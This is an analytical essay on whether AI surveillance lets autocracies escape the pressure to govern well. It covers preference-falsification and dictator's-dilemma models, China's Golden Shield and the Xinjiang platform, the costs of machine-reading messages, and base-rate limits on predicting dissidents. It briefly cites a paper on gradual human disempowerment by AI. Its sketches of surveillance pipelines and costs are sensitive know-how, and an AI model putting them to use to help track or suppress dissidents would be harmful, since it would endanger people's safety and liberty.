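# AI surveillance, authoritarian control and the incentive to govern well

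## Why governments without free elections serve their citizens at all

Artificial intelligence makes it cheaper for a state to identify people, follow their movements, read what they write and guess which of them will oppose it. Some argue that this protects autocratic rulers against revolt, and that rulers who no longer fear revolt have less reason to govern efficiently or give citizens what they want.

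An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers in free and fair elections. Autocracies include one-party states, juntas, ruling monarchies, and governments that hold elections but ensure that they win. AI surveillance is the use of machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) to identify people, link records about them, interpret what they say or do, and flag them for attention. Democracies also use it. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six such systems, from American number-plate readers to a Chinese policing platform, and found features that assist authoritarian practices under both kinds of government. The argument about revolt concerns only autocracies, because voters who can dismiss a government give it a reason to perform that does not depend on fear of revolt.

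An autocrat can lose power to insiders, through a coup, or to the population, through an uprising. He can use repression and co-optation against an uprising. Repression is the use or threat of force, detention or other penalties against opponents. It can be reactive, as when police clear a square that protesters already hold, or preventive, as when they detain the likely leaders before anyone has organised anything. Repression is targeted when it falls on chosen individuals and indiscriminate when it falls on a whole district or ethnic group.

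Co-optation means keeping people loyal or passive by giving them benefits. Some benefits, such as jobs and contracts, go to selected people, while public goods, such as clinics, schools and safety, are open to everyone in an area. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, explains why stable autocracies rely on public goods when they need millions of people to acquiesce. A regime has to pay for private favours person by person, but a clinic serves everyone in a district, however many of them are discontented. Both sides can also cheat on private favours, since the ruler can stop paying once the danger has passed and the opponent can take the money and protest anyway. Routine mass violence also works poorly because it lowers economic output, draws foreign sanctions and can provoke the uprising that the ruler feared.

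### What the ruler and his opponents do not know

Arresting a few organisers would cost a ruler less than building clinics for a whole province, but he usually does not know whom to arrest because citizens hide their opinion of the regime from those above them. Xu calls this the vertical information problem. Opponents also face a horizontal problem, since each may hate the government without knowing how many neighbours feel the same. Nobody can therefore judge whether a protest would draw forty people or forty thousand.

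Both problems come largely from what the economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification, which is hiding one's real political opinion because it is dangerous to show it. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a model of how it can hold a regime up and then bring it down. Each citizen in the model has a private preference, x, and chooses a public position, y, for a payoff

V = R(y) + N(y | x).

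R stands for reputation, the rewards and punishments that follow from a person's public stance. R rises as the side he takes grows. N stands for integrity, which falls when he professes a view he does not hold. The outcome of the struggle is not part of the sum, because one ordinary person's voice hardly changes it.

In Kuran's model, each citizen has a threshold, which is the share of the population that must openly oppose the government before they would join in. Those who most want change have the lowest thresholds. In one of Kuran's examples, everybody publicly supports the government, and this is stable as long as people expect less than 20 per cent of the population to join the opposition. If an event pushes that expectation above 20 per cent, the keenest opponents declare themselves, their number draws in the less keen, and this continues until the government has no public supporters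 left. In another example, with less private discontent and weaker rewards for opposing, no rise in expectations, however large, can start a revolution. The two countries look the same from outside because every citizen in both publicly supports the government.

East Germany looked like that for decades. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, recounts that 500,000 people joined a revolt in June 1953, that the state put it down by force, and that mass demonstrations then disappeared until the autumn of 1989. From 25 September, people in Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row, and more than 300,000 came on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later, and within a year the state had ceased to exist. Kuran (1991) writes in *Now out of Never* that the East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

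The Iranian revolution had also come as a surprise a decade earlier. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. In December, Kuran reports, Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere he could live after his permission to stay in France expired the following April.

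Kuran's model makes it harder to explain why autocrats provide services. Services reduce private discontent, but in the model a rise in private discontent can only prepare a revolution, not start one by itself. He cites research on France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between collective violence and mass discontent. Rulers can also use penalties, which make open opposition more damaging to a citizen's reputation, so that each citizen waits for a bigger crowd before joining it. A ruler who could see everybody's threshold for joining might find that he needed very little of either services or penalties. Since he cannot, he provides services partly as insurance against a danger of unknown size.

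### Loyalty, repression and the dictator's dilemma

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) looks at the same ignorance from the ruler's side. He observes that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether his subjects adore him or merely obey him. His example is Nero, who was vain about his lyre playing. The Greek cities gave him every available prize for it, and he decided that only the Greeks knew how to listen. The dilemma is that the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him what they think, so he knows less about the danger he is in.

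In Wintrobe's theory, a ruler's power comes from a combination of loyalty and repression. *Purge to succeed* (1999), a Times Higher Education review of his book, adds that the ruler can change the level of repression at once, while the stock of loyalty is fixed in the short run. Public services can build loyalty, but only slowly, since a new school earns goodwill over years, if at all.

How a ruler uses extra security depends on his goals. Wintrobe's *The tinpot and the totalitarian* (1998) takes up a distinction popularized by the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick. A "tinpot" such as Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines represses only as much as he must to stay in office and spends the proceeds of power on himself. A totalitarian ruler intervenes massively in people's economic and social lives in pursuit of a utopian goal. Wintrobe (2001), in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*,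 showed that when the economy performs better, tinpots lower repression and totalitarians raise it. Prosperity lets the tinpot relax because he already has the power he needs, whereas the totalitarian uses any additional support to extend his control.

The argument about surveillance best fits the tinpot dictator, who provides services only to stay in office and will cut them if he safely can. A ruler with a project, such as industrialising the country or winning a war, may keep building schools after the danger of revolt has gone, because the project requires literate people.

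Wintrobe also inferred that more repressive dictators have more to fear. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, show that this need not follow, because a large security force hides discontent but also makes it cheaper to head off a revolt. Their model contains both effects, and invented numbers make it easy to follow. Let the ruler and the opposition both start from a 40 per cent chance, p, that the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always gets a cheering crowd. An unpopular one gets it with probability q, which rises with repression, since frightened people cheer. After seeing the crowd cheer, both sides put the chance that he is popular at

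p / (p + (1 − p)q).

In a mild regime, with q at 0.1, that comes to 87 per cent, and an opposition that acts only when its chance of success exceeds 30 per cent does not challenge the ruler. In a harsh regime, with q at 0.8, the figure is 45 per cent, only slightly above the initial 40, and the same opposition has reason to act. The ruler must either call out his forces, perhaps unnecessarily, or trust the applause. He calls them out if repression has made that easy enough, which is why Gehlbach and colleagues find that the most repressive rulers mobilise every time and survive, while moderately repressive ones may risk not doing so. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania trusted the applause in December 1989, when he addressed a crowd that his own party had assembled in Bucharest, but the crowd jeered him and he was dead within four days.

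In that model the ruler and the opposition always see the same crowd. Surveillance could give the ruler an advantage, because an agency that reads private messages learns things that opponents do not know about one another. He could then call out his forces only when he needed them. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that he would learn much. They argue that systems trained on a fearful population learn from signals that people have censored or faked, so AI hides the ruler's ignorance but does not reduce it. This objection is stronger against attempts to measure loyalty across a whole population than against the tracking of known suspects. Anastasopoulos and Lian grant that AI can confirm the identity of someone whom the police already have in view.

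### Trains that run on time

Suppose that a state runs every train to the minute and ignores every petition. The trains carry coal, conscripts and commuters where the planners want them to go. A village that asks for a station gets no reply, and neither does the next one. Such a state is efficient, in that it wastes little in reaching the government's aims. It is not responsive, because those aims do not follow what citizens want. Government performance means efficiency and responsiveness together, and a country can have a great deal of one and almost none of the other. (The reverse case exists too: a ministry that grants every petition and loses half the money on the way.)

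*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how societies might gradually lose control to AI, describes the train state on a larger scale. Automated government could bring lower crime, less petty corruption, higher tax revenue and better-run services, while citizens found it increasingly hard to influence any of it. The paper counts that loss of influence as a harm even if the government runs well.

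Fear of revolt mainly encourages responsiveness, since a ruler has to keep people who might rise up tolerably content with what the state does. A ruler who lives off the economy also has a reason to want efficiency, because he loses money when officials waste it, whether or not anyone is plotting against him. Surveillance could therefore weaken responsiveness without reducing efficiency. Efficiency might also suffer, but for a different reason. In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose later, so he chooses subordinates more for loyalty than for competence, and his decisions get worse.

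A government that ignores a petition may still act on the grievance. Officials who read people's messages may learn that a district wants a clinic and build one without being asked. That would count as responsiveness, since the government's aims would have moved toward what citizens want, but citizens would still have no way to insist. Xu notes that earlier scholars expected better information to lead autocrats to make more concessions of this sort.

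### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the case that AI surveillance worsens autocratic government needs four premises:

1. Fear of revolt is one reason autocrats provide services.
2. AI surveillance lowers the risk of revolt at a given level of discontent.
3. A ruler at lower risk of revolt gains less by providing services.
4. No other pressure on the ruler makes up the loss.

If all of them hold, an autocracy with AI surveillance will govern worse than it would have without it. Rising school budgets in a growing economy do not refute this, because they might have risen faster without the surveillance. The phrase "at a given level of discontent" is needed because good services also make a ruler safe, and a ruler who relies on them for his safety has a strong reason to maintain them.

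The least controversial part is that fear of revolt has some effect on services. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even autocracies need some popular support or acquiescence to function, and that the implicit threat of unrest forces them to respond to the popular will. Xu adds that a ruler may want to prevent unrest even when nobody could overthrow him, because disorder harms the economy from which he draws his income. But the effect is not strong everywhere. Kuran cites the economist Gordon Tullock, who observed in 1987 that horrendously inefficient regimes, such as those of Albania and North Korea, tend to survive as long as their elites stay united. Albania's communist government fell a few years later, but North Korea's outlasted it by decades. Some rulers have responded to the fear of revolt almost entirely with repression, so their countries have few services for surveillance to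 erode.

A ruler who is safer from overthrow may have less incentive to provide good services, and formal models can make this claim precise. Xu defends a version in which a ruler who can identify the most determined opponents arrests them and spends less on keeping everyone else content, and reports supporting evidence from Chinese counties.

A ruler who depends on taxpayers has a reason to look after them, even without free elections. States have needed their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes much of what governments do for people, including public education, to this dependence. Rulers also depend on police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Surveillance alone removes none of these pressures. The paper reaches its bleaker conclusion by supposing that AI will also replace the workers who pay taxes and the officers who might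 disobey. Such a state would resemble a rentier state, which lives on income that requires little work from its citizens, such as oil revenue. If surveillance frees rulers from the fear of revolt, whether they still have a reason to govern well depends heavily on how far automation extends beyond the security services.

The claim that surveillance lowers the risk of revolt predates AI. States kept files and paid informers long before machine learning, and according to Sania and colleagues, AI changes the cost and labour of watching people on a large scale. China's Golden Shield Project, the police system behind Xu's county evidence, shows that the change has been gradual. The central government approved the project and began funding it in 2001. The first phase consisted mainly of population databases, identity tracking and tools for monitoring the internet, and the second concentrated on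 street cameras. Facial recognition and other AI came later, and Xu wrote in 2020 that their integration had only started.

Evidence from the early phases therefore applies only partly to AI surveillance. A database helps an officer look up someone whose name he already has, but somebody still has to read the intercepted messages. AI can read them, and it can flag people no officer had thought to check. If it flags them accurately, results from the database years understate how much surveillance can now help a ruler. If it mostly flags the wrong people, those results may come from the period when surveillance was most useful, because officers had some reason to check the names they looked up.

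## How AI lets a state identify and follow individuals

To find its opponents among millions of people, a state has to collect traces of what people do, attach a name to each trace, combine the traces into one file per person, interpret them, and send somebody when a file looks suspicious. Police forces have done parts of this with ordinary databases for decades. Machine learning has mainly changed how they match faces to names and interpret text, speech and video.

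Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* uses public sources to count the countries with at least one of four AI tools: facial recognition, smart-city sensor networks, data-driven policing and automatic monitoring of social media. His 2022 update found such tools in 97 countries, 52 of them democracies. The count does not measure how many people the tools monitor or whether they work. After the Pakistani government installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, for example, crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat over the next several years.

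AI surveillance is most fully documented in China, whose companies also equip much of the rest of the world. According to Feldstein, two of them, Hikvision and Dahua, hold nearly 40 per cent of the global market for surveillance cameras.

### Putting a name to a face

Most of the data used to identify and follow people comes from things they do for other reasons. A phone stays in contact with nearby masts so that calls can reach it, and this reveals roughly where its owner is. Card payments, train bookings and social media posts also leave records. Computers stored all of this data before anyone applied machine learning to it. Often the law ties the records to a name. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 Human Rights Watch report, explains that people in China need a national identity card for many public and private services. Records of those services therefore carry an identity number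 from the start.

Camera footage doesn't identify the people in it, so an officer with a suspect's photograph once had to watch the footage to find that person. According to *The party's AI*, a policy brief from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), this changed in the 2010s, when advances in computer vision made facial recognition reliable. China publishes no total for its cameras, but the brief reports that outside estimates generally run to hundreds of millions.

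Facial recognition software first locates a face in an image. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Engineers train the network on many photographs so that pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. To identify someone, the software scores how similar the new list is to each list in a database and reports a match when a score exceeds a threshold.

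The operator sets the threshold. Raising it reduces false positives (matches with the wrong person) but increases false negatives (people in the database whom the software misses). The number of errors also depends on the number of comparisons. Suppose the threshold lets two strangers match once in a million comparisons. A hotel that checks a guest's face against the photograph on the identity card he presents makes one comparison, so a stranger with a borrowed card will almost never pass. Police who search for an unknown face among 10 million photographs should expect about ten wrong matches, whether or not the right person is in the database. A station that compares 100,000 passengers a day with a list of 1,000 wanted people makes 100 million comparisons and produces about 100 false alarms a day. To deal with these, the police can raise the threshold and miss more of the people they want,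 or they can have an officer check every match.

Police can act quickly when the system makes a correct match. In 2020 the newspaper of China's Ministry of Public Security reported that a police system in Hangzhou had identified a man in the street as a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Ryan and colleagues cite the story, but a ministry newspaper has no reason to report how often the system misidentifies people.

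Covering one's face gives limited protection, because the police can also identify people with phone trackers and biometric databases, which they acquired in the same years as the cameras. Ryan and colleagues report that after the "White Paper" protests against Covid-19 lockdowns in 2022, the authorities went to the homes of people who had covered their faces and had never dealt with the police before, and warned them.

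### One file per person

An ordinary computer can easily link records once each one carries the person's identity number. China's Golden Shield Project did this on a national scale in the 2000s. Xu describes a local platform with a database of each resident's photograph, identity number, address and household members, connected to similar databases across the country. A second database listed people for "high-priority monitoring" because officials thought they threatened social order or the regime. Terminals at hotels, internet cafés, stations, airports and ticket offices scanned identity cards and let the police follow the people on that list.

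Police could, for instance, use the system to stop petitioners, people who take grievances about local officials to a higher level of government. If a listed petitioner books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the platform notifies the local police bureau, which sends officers to intercept her. The director of a subdistrict office in Sichuan told Xu this in 2015. The computer only has to find the same number in two lists, which takes no machine learning.

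Golden Shield's internet software searched websites, forums and social media for keywords and reported signs of unrest to the police. The police could trace a post through its internet address and then look up the author in the population database. They also had tools to disrupt websites or insert fabricated posts into a discussion. The street cameras of the second phase began with a pilot programme, the 3111 Initiative, whose first systems started operating in 2008. By 2012 the programme had covered about 660 of China's roughly 3,000 counties and districts.

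AI lets a state add records that carry no identity number, such as a face on film, a number plate or a recorded voice, to a person's file. It does not by itself make separate offices share their data. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, a Financial Times investigation (Olcott, 2026), found that ageing hardware and fragmented software were still holding China's network back.

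Some cities have set up a "city brain", a control centre that combines many streams of data. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district opened in 2018 and tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to breaches of waste disposal rules. A Shanghai news outlet wrote in 2019 that the centre shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police. By 2021 it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. Ryan and colleagues note that the same infrastructure therefore serves both public services and social control. For example, a camera that helps the district collect rubbish promptly can also raise an alarm when a crowd gathers.

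### What language models add

Keyword software finds posts that contain a listed word. It misses people who use a nickname or a joke, and it flags people who use the word innocently. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can search for posts that fit a description, such as complaints about the mayor in any wording. It can search transcripts of phone calls the same way, so the police no longer have to guess which words their opponents will use.

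Similar models have changed how operators search video. Olcott reports that users of Hikvision's latest products can type a phrase such as "a woman wearing a red hat" and retrieve the matching footage. The previous system could search automatically only if the police already had a matching image. Other software watches for growing crowds, erratic driving, and people who linger by bridges and may be suicidal. These functions can pick out people who are not on any list. Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies Chinese surveillance, told Olcott that the old system was poor at working out the intentions of people the police were not already watching.

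It is harder to establish how much of this the police use. Executives told Olcott that police forces with the new equipment, notably in Hangzhou, were already saving a lot of time. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its city brain had integrated DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to help process data. Many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year, and one in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said its system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles' features. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* adds that police in Chengdu connected the model to their data centres.

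Such announcements show that a bureau has the software, but they reveal little about how officers use it. Bureaus also have a reason to look modern, because Beijing is pressing them to adopt AI. Ryan and colleagues judged in December 2025 that city brains and the surveillance networks around them were still at a relatively early stage in applying generative AI. Pudong, whose plans call for a leap "from smart to intelligent", had not yet announced how it used language models.

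Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of the censoring online and can delete banned material within seconds. They also read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still needed people to make cultural and political judgements.

Olcott examined 12 procurement tenders, with budgets from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, set aside 900,000 yuan (about 132,000 dollars) for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour, about 750 dollars a camera. Analysts estimate that the first generation of hardware and installation cost 300 billion yuan, so the authorities appear to be adding AI to the old network instead of building a new one. Some keep their cameras and replace only the servers that collect the footage. A tender does not guarantee that the equipment will be delivered or will work, and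 some local governments have paid late or not at all. Hikvision announced in 2024 that it was pulling out of five contracts in Xinjiang, which a person with direct knowledge attributed to payment problems.

Other evidence concerns systems that may not exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes two users whose ChatGPT accounts the company closed. One wanted help with project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six foreign social media platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. The other, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used either tool. The second tool would not be new in principle, since Golden Shield already compared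 ticket purchases with a police list.

A director at iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, claimed that its software could infer whether someone was talking indirectly about a crime and that its speech model handled 202 Chinese dialects, according to The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*. Minority languages are harder to monitor because commercial developers have little reason to build good models for a few million speakers. Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese state was therefore paying for models that could monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and had begun testing some of them.

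### From an alert to a knock on the door

The most detailed evidence of what happens after an alert comes from Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about residents and tells officials whom to investigate. It became central to a campaign in which, by credible estimates, the authorities held up to one million people in political education camps. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the platform's phone app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers could see which tasks the app assigned to officials, but not how the central system made its calculations, because they had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers.

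The platform collects data from cameras, checkpoints, package deliveries, electricity use, petrol stations and sensors that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Officials also enter details such as a person's height and blood type, and can assign people to 36 types that receive special attention. The platform sends an alert if, for example, the person who buys petrol for a car is not its registered owner, or a phone disappears from the network. An alert about unusual electricity use gives the dates and the meter reading. An officer then investigates, chooses a reason from a menu that includes new appliances, renovation and "no explanation", and records whether the police should look further.

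Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform appeared to work by simple "if a, then b" rules, but could not tell how far it used more advanced analysis. Sania and colleagues include the platform among their six cases, which they limited to systems with credible evidence of machine learning or other advanced statistics. Both accounts can be true, since cameras can use AI to recognise a face and pass the result to a system that applies a fixed rule. Even without sophisticated prediction, the platform could put enormous numbers of people under suspicion, because it combined broad criteria with records of everyone's daily life.

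The platform also had gaps. When an identity card disappeared from the records, an officer could choose "left Xinjiang" as the explanation. Human Rights Watch inferred from this that the platform might not be connected to police systems elsewhere in China, which would have shown where the person had gone.

At a checkpoint, the platform can recognise someone by identity card, face or phone. The app's code contains three responses to a match: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after his release from a detention centre. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and officers took him to a police station, where they told him to keep away from public places. They said they updated the list every day. After another alarm at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks,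 although nobody was guarding him.

Few responses are fully automatic, and those mostly concern minor matters or online posts. In 2023, Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, sought bids for software to detect illegal parking and street trading and "intelligently enforce the law", perhaps by sending fines electronically. Interrogations and arrests still need officers, who could in principle correct a mistaken alert.

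In practice, officials may have little freedom to overrule these systems. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions of the Xinjiang platform wrongly classified some people as high-risk, and that the police had orders to follow it without question. In Shanghai, a system for prosecutors compares their decisions with its own recommendations. A prosecutor who declines to bring charges that it recommends has to explain why and send an approval form to a superior. The Xinjiang app also monitored officials, scoring them on how well they completed their tasks.

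### What it costs to read everyone's messages

If 50 million people in a country each send 100 messages a day, at 20 tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) per message, they produce 100 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, running every message through a language model would cost the state 10,000 dollars a day, or about 7 cents per person per year. At ten times that price, the yearly bill would still be under 40 million dollars.

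A state with 50 million citizens could not hire people to read five billion messages a day at any reasonable cost. At three seconds a message, the work would take about 520,000 readers working eight hours a day, or one for every 96 citizens.

At the end of the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers in a country of some 16 million. That is roughly one employee for every 180 people and one informer for every 90, yet the Stasi still did not read everything. Its informers reported what colleagues and friends said in private. A language model can process those conversations only if someone writes them down or a microphone picks them up, so AI can replace the clerks who opened letters more easily than it can replace informers.

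The 10,000-dollar figure also leaves out a lot of computing. A model needs instructions, and sending 200 tokens of them with every 20-token message would multiply the cost by eleven, although the state can reduce this by giving the instructions once for a batch of messages. Many messages make sense only alongside earlier ones, which the model would have to process again. Storage and the model's written answers also cost money.

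The state also has to obtain the messages. It can order domestic companies to hand them over, but not foreign services outside its reach. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decode a message, so copying it in transit does not reveal what it says. A state that cannot read encrypted messages can still punish people for having the tools to send them. In Xinjiang, the police app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and software for bypassing censorship, and officers stopped people and plugged their phones into a machine.

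Even the messages a state can read may reveal little. Many former Xinjiang residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything substantial to relatives, to neighbours or on social media.

Following up on flagged messages could cost far more than having a model read them all. If the model flags one message in 10,000, it produces 500,000 alerts a day. Spending five minutes on each would occupy about 5,200 officers, and a two-hour visit for each would take 125,000. Another model could sort the alerts first and discard the weakest. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) argues that AI surveillance can reduce the Communist Party's reliance on human police officers. In Xinjiang, however, the authorities used a great deal of labour alongside the data they collected. From 2014 they sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit and monitor residents,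 and one official wrote that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. That is one visitor for every 65 of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, close to the Stasi's ratio when its staff and informers are counted together. The 200,000 may not all have served at the same time, and they do not include the regular police.

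## How well AI can predict who will dissent

The software's flags are worth an officer's time only if enough of them are right, which depends on the task. The software may have to recognise someone whose photograph the police already hold, or forecast where a protest or strike will break out. The hardest task is to search a whole population for people who have not yet opposed the government but will. Anastasopoulos and Lian consider this a different kind of problem from recognising a known suspect, not just a harder one.

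### Forecasting protests and strikes

A large protest is easier to foresee than an individual's decision to join one, because organisers have to tell thousands of people when and where to come. *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction* (2025), a study of Indian news articles, starts from this assumption. In *Twitter Reveals*, Bahrami, Findik and colleagues (2018) cite research suggesting that about 75 per cent of legal protests are planned in advance. They used Twitter posts to predict protests against President-elect Donald Trump, with an average accuracy of over 75 per cent.

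Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, tried something similar in an autocracy. They used about 95 per cent of the posts published between 2009 and 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese counterpart of Twitter. Their deliberately crude method flagged a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, whenever anyone there posted a word connected with strikes. Over three years and 316 prefectures, it flagged 115 of 130 known strikes a day before they happened.

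The alarm also went off on 104,241 of the 346,020 prefecture-days, or 30 per cent. Random alarms at that rate would have preceded about 39 of the strikes, so the posts did contain useful information, but only about one alarm in 900 came before a strike on the list. Qin and colleagues estimated that people could read all the posts behind the false alarms in 2,080 hours, about one person's working year. Some alarms counted as false were correct, because the list was incomplete. In posts from the 100 busiest prefecture-days, the researchers found 23 of the listed strikes and 14 that the list had missed. They chose to study strikes partly because censors were less likely to delete posts about them, so the method might work less well for more sensitive protests.

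Even a few days' warning can help a government. In 2013 residents of Chengdu used Weibo to call for a demonstration on Saturday 4 May against a planned chemical plant. The city government noticed, made that weekend working days and required students to be in school. Qin and colleagues report that a few hundred people turned up, while a similar protest in Kunming that day drew more than 10,000.

Forecasts based on news headlines have been less successful. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026), in *From Seasonality to Semantics*, tried to forecast one day ahead whether protesters would block any of six main roads in Bolivia, and tested their models on 1,762 days. Given one day with a roadblock and one without, their best model rated the first as riskier 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability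 and what happened (1 for a roadblock, 0 for none), was 0.220. Lower is better, and a model that used only past roadblocks and the calendar scored 0.247. But protesters blocked roads on roughly 40 per cent of days, so forecasting a 40 per cent chance every day would have scored 0.24.

Once an uprising is under way, its course may be easier to forecast. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (Siddiqui and Roy, 2025) examines the protests that drove out Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024. Its model explained about 65 per cent of the variation in protest in data held back for testing. The strongest predictor was excessive force against protesters, which could not have helped the government predict the first march. Force had no statistically significant effect on protest until about 16 July, when police killed six protesters and a video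 of one death spread online. After that, force brought more people onto the streets.

### Ten opponents among a million people

Police can use a forecast to decide where to send officers, but not whom to arrest beforehand. To identify future opponents, software has to score people and flag those above a threshold, so it has the same trade-off between false positives and false negatives as facial recognition. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They argue that better AI cannot remove it, because dissidents are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and fear makes the data unreliable, as do officials who report what their superiors want to hear.

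The rarity of dissidents matters because of Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that a flagged person really is an opponent. If O means "is an opponent" and F means "is flagged",

P(O | F) = P(F | O) P(O) / [P(F | O) P(O) + P(F | not O) P(not O)].

P(O) is the base rate, the share of the population who are opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a million people, ten of them real threats, and a system that is 99 per cent accurate. If that holds both ways, the system flags 99 per cent of opponents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The rule then gives

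0.99 × 0.00001 / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001.

The system flags about ten opponents and 10,000 other people, so only about one in a thousand flagged people is an opponent. The police could raise the threshold until it flagged only one harmless person in 10,000. If that meant missing half the opponents, the list would contain five opponents and 100 others.

The base rate depends on whom the ruler is looking for. Few people would organise a protest, but many may dislike the government. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell American Republicans from Democrats by their Reddit comments on general subjects. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged each user's comments, and the researchers combined its most confident judgements. It scored 0.80 on a measure that accounts for both kinds of error,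 where guessing would score 0.5. Since the two groups were almost equal in size, this means the model classified about four in five users correctly.

Suppose a test correctly classifies 80 per cent of a government's opponents and 80 per cent of everyone else. In a country where 30 per cent of people oppose the government, it would flag 240,000 opponents and 140,000 others per million people. That is accurate enough to help estimate which districts are discontented. If the police used a test with the same accuracy to look for ten organisers among a million people, it would flag eight of them and about 200,000 other people. Prediction would also be harder in a real autocracy than on Reddit, where users had little reason to hide their politics. Lee and colleagues made the task easier still by choosing users whose comments had won approval in a Republican or a Democratic forum.

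### How much better tests would help

Better software can reduce the number of people wrongly flagged by being more accurate, although Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. If the search were 99.99 per cent accurate for both opponents and everyone else, it would flag ten opponents and only 100 others.

The police can also give everyone on the list a second test. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, meaning that a harmless person who fails one test is no more likely than anyone else to fail the other. The list then shrinks quickly:

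| Tests failed | Opponents left on the list | Others left on the list | Chance that a listed person is an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

Real tests wrongly flag some of the same people. A journalist may talk to dissidents, travel to trouble spots and use encrypted messages, so tests of her contacts, movements and phone could all flag her. Suppose that a tenth of the 10,000 harmless people on the first list live in ways that every test would flag. About 1,090 harmless people would then remain after the second test and 1,001 after the third, and more tests of the same sort would hardly reduce the number.

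Interviews and informers' reports can correct some of these errors because they use different information. Some surveillance systems already combine software with human judgement. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes leaked documents about internet monitoring technology that China exports. The software flags suspicious users and traffic, and analysts then review the alerts, adjust the software's sensitivity and decide what to do. A government can therefore still search for opponents when they are rare, although the search is expensive.

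A regime may not know how accurate its tests are. If the police detain a woman because software flagged her, they never learn whether she would have organised a protest. The 99 per cent in the example is assumed, not measured on any working system. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024) reports Feldstein's view that security agencies often exaggerate how powerful their systems are, and that it is hard to tell how well the systems perform because agencies do not share data.

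### What a false alarm costs the ruler

False positives restrain a ruler only if they have consequences he wants to avoid. Two-hour visits to all 10,010 people on the first list would take about 20,000 hours, a year's work for ten officers. A state with a million people could spare them. An officer who visits someone to say that the police are watching does not need to know whether that person is an organiser. The visit may deter a real organiser, and the ruler may also benefit from frightening someone harmless.

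Imprisoning the same 10,000 people would cost far more, and their families and employers would notice. Even so, some governments accept errors on this scale. The authorities in Xinjiang treated so many people as suspects that they can hardly have expected every detainee to be a threat.

Warning visits also become less effective if the police make too many of them. If the software scored everyone again each month and its errors fell on different people every time, about 11 per cent of harmless residents would get a visit within a year. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that false positives teach citizens that obedience does not guarantee safety. The penalties in Kuran's model deter less if they also fall on people who keep quiet. So a ruler can tolerate many false positives, but he still needs people to believe they are safer if they obey.

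### Adaptation and self-censorship

People who know what the police look for can avoid detection by using coded language, moving from public posts to private chats or leaving their phones at home. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people know someone is acting on it. Software trained on older behaviour then misses opponents who have adapted, until somebody retrains it.

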